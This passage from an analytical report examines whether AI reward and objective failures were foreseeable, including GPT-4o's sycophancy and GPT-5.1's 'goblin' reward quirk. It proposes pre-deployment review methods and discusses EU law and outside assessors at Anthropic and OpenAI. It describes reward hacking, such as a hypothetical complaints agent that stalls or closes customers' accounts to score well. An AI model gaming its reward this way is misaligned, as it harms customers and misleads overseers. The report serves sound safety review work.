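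The evidence suggests that OpenAI had at least a general warning before GPT-5.1. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, published about half a year earlier, OpenAI wrote of its reward signals that "each one has its quirks". Researchers also knew that graders can come to favour surface features, such as answer length. That knowledge would have been a reason to test for length, but not to suspect a problem with goblins in particular.

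OpenAI found the cause by comparing how the reward scored answers with and without the creature words. A broader comparison would list every word that is more common in high-scoring answers, so nobody would have to think of goblins first. But the list might include many harmless words, and someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

The behaviour was easier to foresee in later models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent, but the increase did not seem alarming. GPT-5.4 then showed a bigger increase. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins immediately. From GPT-5.4 onwards, the company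 had a record of the behaviour in its own models, though it did not yet know which reward was responsible.

### Facebook's warnings after launch

People often cite Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed as a failure that the company knew about. In January of that year, the company announced that it would favour posts likely to lead to "meaningful social interactions", which it measured partly by comments, reshares and reactions. Posts that make people angry also attract comments. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021 show Facebook's researchers warning that the change was rewarding outrage.

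Those warnings describe what the researchers saw after the new ranking was in use. They are good evidence that Facebook could have corrected the formula sooner, but they don't show whether anyone expected the problem when the company adopted the formula, so they can't support any of the four grades. A memo from 2017 that made the same point would be a direct warning.

### Foresight and action

The other four cases differ in what was missing when things went wrong.

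| Case | Grade | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Known mechanism | A test for a risk that staff were already discussing, and the willingness to delay a launch on testers' unease |
| Health-care algorithm | Known mechanism, or a general warning on a strict reading | Someone to connect a published finding with the choice of proxy |
| Google's penalty | Known mechanism, if the run came after March 2025 | A check on what text the grader received |
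| Goblins in GPT-5.1 | At least a general warning | Any idea of which feature the reward favoured |

Only the goblin case looks like a clear failure of foresight. Nobody seems to have known the relevant fact, and an ordinary discussion of the reward probably would not have revealed it.

The health-care algorithm is harder to classify. Published research already showed that some patients cost less than their illnesses would suggest, but the people who could have used this fact apparently never considered it. Safety engineers would call the failure foreseeable, because a routine question about which patients fit that description would have led to the research. But the failure also involved a choice about what to measure, and testing software only against cost will not reveal that cost is the problem.

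In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI already knew that models can flatter people, regarded this as a fault, and had researchers working on related problems, so trying harder to imagine the failure would have helped little. OpenAI lacked a test for flattery whose results could block a release. To address this, it promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing even when quantitative results look good.

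If Google's team knew of the 2025 research, it did not need more imagination or caution to avoid its mistake. A team can know that it should not penalise written reasoning and still connect the wrong text to the grader. OpenAI's automatic scan of its past training addresses that kind of mistake better than further discussion of risks would.

These distinctions matter when people argue about whether a failure was "predictable". The goblin case is a good example for researchers who say that strong optimisation finds flaws no designer could name. GPT-4o is a weaker example, although a critic who saw only the outcomes might find both cases equally strange.

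### Why these cases give no frequency

Four cases are too few to show that designers could have known the mechanism about three times out of four, and the cases were not drawn at random. They are famous, or their developers chose to write about them, or researchers obtained unusual access. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that large-scale algorithms are typically proprietary, which keeps outsiders from studying them, and that the algorithm they studied was typical of its industry. Other tools that predict cost may well have had the same flaw, but they do not appear as separate incidents because nobody published an analysis of them.

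A collection of failures can greatly understate how often people foresee flaws. Suppose 1,000 objectives have a serious flaw, and reviewers identify the right mechanism in 500 of them, or 50 percent. Teams fix 400 of those 500 before release, leaving 600 failures, of which only 100 had a correct warning. A historian who studied every failure would find that people had foreseen 17 percent of them. The 400 fixed flaws would be missing from the record because they caused no incidents.

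Publicity can instead raise the share of known failures that look foreseen, because an ignored warning makes a better story than an unexpected failure. If journalists covered all 100 of the failures with warnings but only 20 of the 500 without, 83 percent of the known cases would look foreseen, even with the catch rate unchanged at 50 percent.

Documented cases also leave out false alarms. Suppose reviewers also raised equally specific concerns about 900 of the 9,000 sound objectives. They would then have given 1,400 warnings, of which 500, or 36 percent, were right. The teams had to decide without knowing which warnings were right, but they will seem reckless to someone who reads only about the 100 failures that followed a warning. OpenAI's testers may have been in a similar position, since nobody outside the company knows how many other updates felt slightly off to them.

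Knowing that an objective failed also biases the search for earlier warnings, and nobody has checked the grades above by searching just as hard for warnings about objectives that worked.

Incident databases have the same problems because they start from things that went wrong. Even with better labels for each incident, they would still omit failures that teams prevented and warnings that were not followed by a failure. Only developers could supply that information, by recording every specific concern anyone raised about an objective, when they raised it, how the team responded and what happened next. Even the unusually detailed record of the Avalon-M1 run omits how many flaws the audits caught before training.

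## How pre-deployment review should be designed

Incident records leave out flaws that teams fixed and warnings about failures that never happened, so a developer can find out how well its review works only by tracking reviewers' predictions and their outcomes. Reviewers therefore need to commit to predictions early, work separately so that someone can compare their lists, and record false alarms as well as correct predictions.

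### Seven steps

In the hospital studies, the best hazard analysis caught about two-thirds of reported incidents, and the attack on the DeepSWE coding tasks caught roughly half of the flawed tasks. No single method is good enough, but the methods tend to miss different problems.

| Step | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple checks on the written objective | Rewards that favour doing nothing, guessing, stalling or going round a loop | Bugs in the code that calculates the reward |
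| Separate teams using different methods | Omissions and weaknesses that one group overlooks | Anything outside the description the teams received |
| Search of past failures | Mechanisms that have caused trouble elsewhere | New mechanisms, and old ones nobody published |
| Attack by an AI model | Exploits that take many attempts to find | Tricks beyond the attacker's ability |
| Simulation of use | Common misbehaviour, and large changes in its rate | Rare failures and new kinds of use |
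| Staged release with monitoring | Failures that only real users bring about | Harm that the monitors don't recognise |
| Authority to stop | Nothing new, but it prevents release despite a known problem | Problems nobody has found |

The first three steps belong before training, when the reward is still easy to change. The attack should also start then and continue during training, because the model may learn tricks that the attacker could not find. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, makes a similar point about outside testing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

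Reviewers need to see the environment and the running code as well as the formula, since calculator hacking and Google's misplaced penalty both came from implementation errors.

A full hazard analysis of every objective would be slow, but Mylius notes that a team can apply STPA in stages, starting with the losses it most wants to avoid. Searching past failures is also getting easier. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes how the company will track and disclose misalignment, and was accompanied by six reports from the previous six months.

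### Two teams and one reward

Suppose a company wants to train an agent to handle customers' complaints. For each complaint, the agent earns

r = S − 0.02m

S is 1 if the customer does not reopen the complaint within 24 hours and 0 otherwise, and m is the number of minutes the agent takes. A reviewer compares two simple policies. Under the first, the agent works on the problem for 10 minutes, and 90 percent of customers are satisfied enough not to reopen the complaint. Under the second, the agent spends one minute sending each customer the same message, which promises a reply from a specialist within two days. Most customers wait for the reply, so 80 percent do not reopen the complaint within 24 hours.

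Working: 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

Stalling: 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78

Stalling scores higher, and the company knows this before training. The company extends the window to a week, by which time 70 percent of the stalled customers have complained again, and stalling now scores 0.28.

Next, two teams look for other ways to earn the reward without helping customers. Team A works through STPA's questions and lists 12. Team B holds a pre-mortem and lists 9. Six appear on both lists, so the teams have found 15 different mechanisms. The capture-recapture formula from the warfarin clinics estimates the total as

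(12 + 1) × (9 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 17.6

This suggests that about three remain unseen, although with such short lists the number could plausibly be anywhere from zero to seven. The estimate also depends on who does the matching. If a stricter judge counted only four matches, the estimated total would be 25 and the number unseen would rise from three to eight.

Some of the 15 suspected loopholes will be false alarms. The company writes a short script to test each one, as Osei did for the cleaning robot, and finds that nine earn more reward than doing the task as intended. Team A had listed seven of the nine and team B six, with four on both lists. The formula now gives a total of about 10 real loopholes, so perhaps one has not been found.

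If the two teams' lists overlap only a little, the company should treat that as a warning and bring in a third team. A large overlap is only weak reassurance, because both teams may have missed the same exploits. Suppose the agent can close customers' accounts, and a customer without an account can't reopen a complaint. The agent could then keep complaints from being reopened by closing accounts. If the description given to the teams did not mention this power, neither team would list the exploit and the estimate would not change, though an AI attacker with access to the agent's tools might find it in an afternoon.

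Someone outside the two teams should search the record of past failures, and only after the teams have handed in their lists. If both teams first read the same collection of famous cases, they would list many of the same mechanisms, and the estimate of how many mechanisms both had missed would be too low.

### What six false alarms cost

Six of the 15 warnings were wrong. If each takes half a day to test, the company has spent three days on them, which is little work compared with retraining an agent that has learned to close accounts. A fair assessment of the review would report the nine real loopholes found, the six false alarms, the hours spent, and any loopholes that training or use later exposed.

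The more expensive the response to a warning, the stronger the warning needs to be. If a test costs $500 and the failure would cost $50,000, the test is worth running when the chance of failure is above 1 percent, assuming that the test would reveal the problem and the company could then fix it cheaply. Delaying a release by a month might cost $5 million, which no warning about a $50,000 failure would justify. The expert testers' feeling that the updated GPT-4o was slightly off may not have justified canceling the release, but it surely justified a day of testing to look for the cause.

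Thorough outside review takes much more work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. It examined the speed of Anthropic's progress rather than a reward function, but it gives a rough idea of the effort involved. No developer could put that much work into each of 147 training environments. Simple checks and automated attacks can cover all of them, so people can concentrate on the few objectives that matter most.

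### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 600,000 conversations and sees no failures of a certain kind. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

If a test of 600,000 trials finds no failures, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range for the failure rate is about 3 / 600,000, or 1 in 200,000. A service that handles a billion messages a day could therefore have up to 5,000 failures a day and still be consistent with the test. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

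Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the grader detects every failure and that the test conversations resemble real ones. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 10,000 a day.

OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which it says a test of a million conversations would probably miss. The test would have about a 10 percent chance of finding the failure even once, but a system handling a billion conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

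### Releasing in stages and stopping

Releasing a system to a small group first can reveal failures that testing missed while harming fewer people. If a chatbot fails once in every 200,000 messages, releasing it to a thousandth of its users for a day will produce about five failures in a million messages, compared with 5,000 in a full release on the same day. The chance of at least one failure in the small release is over 99 percent, but if the monitor catches only a fifth of failures, the chance of noticing any falls to 63 percent.

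The developer should decide in advance what result would halt the release, because the decision is easier before anyone has a launch date to meet. Suppose the developer can tolerate one failure per million messages but not five, and its monitor catches every failure. A rule to pause after three failures in the first million messages would stop the worse system 88 percent of the time and needlessly pause the acceptable one 8 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to two would stop the worse system 96 percent of the time but needlessly pause the acceptable one 26 percent of the time.

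Somebody also needs the power to enforce the rule, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on the launch. Otherwise a team can find a problem, discuss it and release the system anyway. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Staged release works poorly for failures that look like success. A hospital that had tried the cost-prediction algorithm on a thousandth of its patients would have seen accurate cost predictions. Monitoring reveals such a failure only if someone has chosen a second measure, such as how ill the selected patients are.

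### A sealed log of predictions

A sealed prediction log is a dated list of what reviewers expect to go wrong, which nobody can change after training or release begins. For the complaints agent, one entry might read, "If the window stays at 24 hours, there is a 60 percent chance that the agent will promise callbacks instead of solving problems. If it does, this will affect 100 to 400 complaints per 1,000." Each entry should also record the information the reviewer had, what the team did about the warning, and why.

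The condition at the start of the prediction matters because the company may extend the window. The predicted failure may then never occur, and a careless scorer would count a useful warning as a false alarm. The company can still test the prediction by training a small agent on the original reward.

Reviewers should also estimate the probability that a serious failure not on the list will occur. Without this entry, a log could look accurate while omitting every failure that mattered. People tend to underestimate what is missing from a list, as the mechanics did with the fault tree. Reviewers could learn from regular scoring whether they do the same.

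An outside assessor or an independent board committee could hold the log. The developer can also publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different hash, so when the log is released, outsiders can confirm that it hasn't been altered, even though they couldn't read its confidential contents before. Each release should have only one official log, because otherwise a company could seal several and reveal only the most flattering.

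One way to score the log is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability a reviewer gave, and o is 1 if the failure occurred and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose 10 of the 100 predictions in a log come true.

| Reviewer | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gives every failure a 90 percent chance | 0.73 |
| Gives every failure a 10 percent chance | 0.09 |
| Gives 16 failures a 50 percent chance, of which 8 occur, and the other 84 a 2 percent chance, of which 2 occur | 0.06 |

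The reviewer who warned about everything made 10 correct warnings but has the worst score. The scorer should separately rate forecasts of how often a behaviour occurs, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's registered forecasts for 20 behaviours are the closest existing example of a sealed log, but OpenAI both made and scored them, and they covered the rates of listed behaviours rather than flaws in a reward.

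After a failure, a log of reviewers' forecasts can protect the developer from unfair blame and the public from false excuses. If five competent reviewers had studied the objective and none had given the failure more than a 2 percent chance, critics would have a weak case for calling it obvious. But if the log showed that a reviewer had given it a 60 percent chance, the company could not claim that the failure was unforeseeable.

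An empty log is weaker evidence, because the reviewers may have been careless or inexperienced. So the company could also ask an outside group for a blind review of the same objective.

Lawyers may object that a written warning could become evidence in a lawsuit, which would tempt companies to keep reviewers quiet. This is a serious problem if the log is voluntary. Regulators could reduce it by requiring every developer to keep a log and by treating a good record of answering warnings as evidence of care.

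### What European law treats as foreseeable

The European Union's AI Act already uses foreseeability as a legal standard. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and any risks revealed by data gathered after release. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance.

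The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It does not define a reasonably foreseeable risk or specify how specifically a provider must foresee one. Article 9 does limit the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information.

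A failure whose mechanism has already been published would probably meet this standard. If a European public authority used a tool like the American cost-prediction algorithm to decide who qualified for health services, the provider would struggle to argue that the problem of unequal spending was unforeseeable. It would be much harder to show that a provider should have foreseen a reward that happens to favour goblins. Regulators will usually consider the question after something has gone wrong, when hindsight makes either failure look easier to predict.

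These duties do not apply yet. Article 9 was due to take effect in August 2026 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. An amending regulation postponed it, and the law firm COBALT says that regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the date is 2 August 2028.

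Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). The Act defines the "systemic risks" of the most capable models partly by the models' reasonably foreseeable negative effects. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to identify systemic risks through a structured process that draws on similar models and past incidents, and to write scenarios for how each risk could arise. They also agree to test for unexpected behaviour and to keep monitoring their models after release.

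The code names four risks that signatories must always consider, including loss of control over a model, so a developer can't excuse itself by saying it had not thought of the general danger. But the code addresses large-scale harm, and many specification failures, including most reward hacks in coding tasks, would be too minor to count.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026 both companies announced programmes for outside assessors, which could make their reviews depend less on their own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff had begun working at Anthropic on 12 August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices,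 with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic said it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether training gives models an incentive to do so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, including those for reward hacking.

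METR and Apollo have different rights to publish. EconoTimes and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, report the terms for METR at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports Apollo's terms.

| Assessor | Developer's power over the report | What the assessor may say about the limits |
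|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No veto; can require redactions in categories set in advance, and decides what falls in them | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

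Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could also be suitable for holding a sealed log. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR's project comes closest of these to checking what a model has learned from its objective. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

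In May, METR (2026) published its finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment. Readers know about the redactions because METR was able to disclose them, but they can't check the evidence themselves.

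Critics think the access is too limited. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

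Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Publishing findings gives an assessor some influence, but not the power to stop a release. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding and independence.

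### Dividing effort between review and monitoring

Safety engineers would put most of the effort before training, when correcting a formula takes almost no work. The check for stalling took two lines of arithmetic. Their critics can point to the hospital teams, which missed about a third or more of the incidents in work they did every day. Beyond some point, more workshops will mostly produce false alarms.

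Alignment researchers who think a team can foresee the kind of failure but not its specific form would keep the workshops short. They would put more effort into AI attackers, reading rollouts during training and limiting how hard a model optimises. This suits a powerful model in a complicated environment. But a team could end up using a lot of compute to discover that tossing a coin earns a quarter of the points. An attacker may also find nothing just because it is too weak.

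People who expect failures to emerge in use would move quickly to a small release and put most of their effort into monitoring. One objection is that this exposes users to failures nobody has found yet, often without their agreement. Monitoring also does little good if a single failure could cause irreversible harm, or if the model is already dangerous inside the company before release.

None of these views suits every system. A game-playing agent on an internal benchmark needs a few simple checks and someone to watch a recording. A company can reasonably leave a chatbot's annoying habits to staged release, because it can reverse the update. An agent that controls medical care or critical infrastructure needs much more review before deployment, since its mistakes may be permanent or take years to notice.

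A developer can adjust the balance between review methods by recording which one found each real flaw and how long that took. It should vary the order of the methods, because whichever comes first will find the easy flaws and so look more effective. On some objectives, the AI attacker should go before the human teams, and on a few, both should work on the same unpatched version without seeing each other's results.
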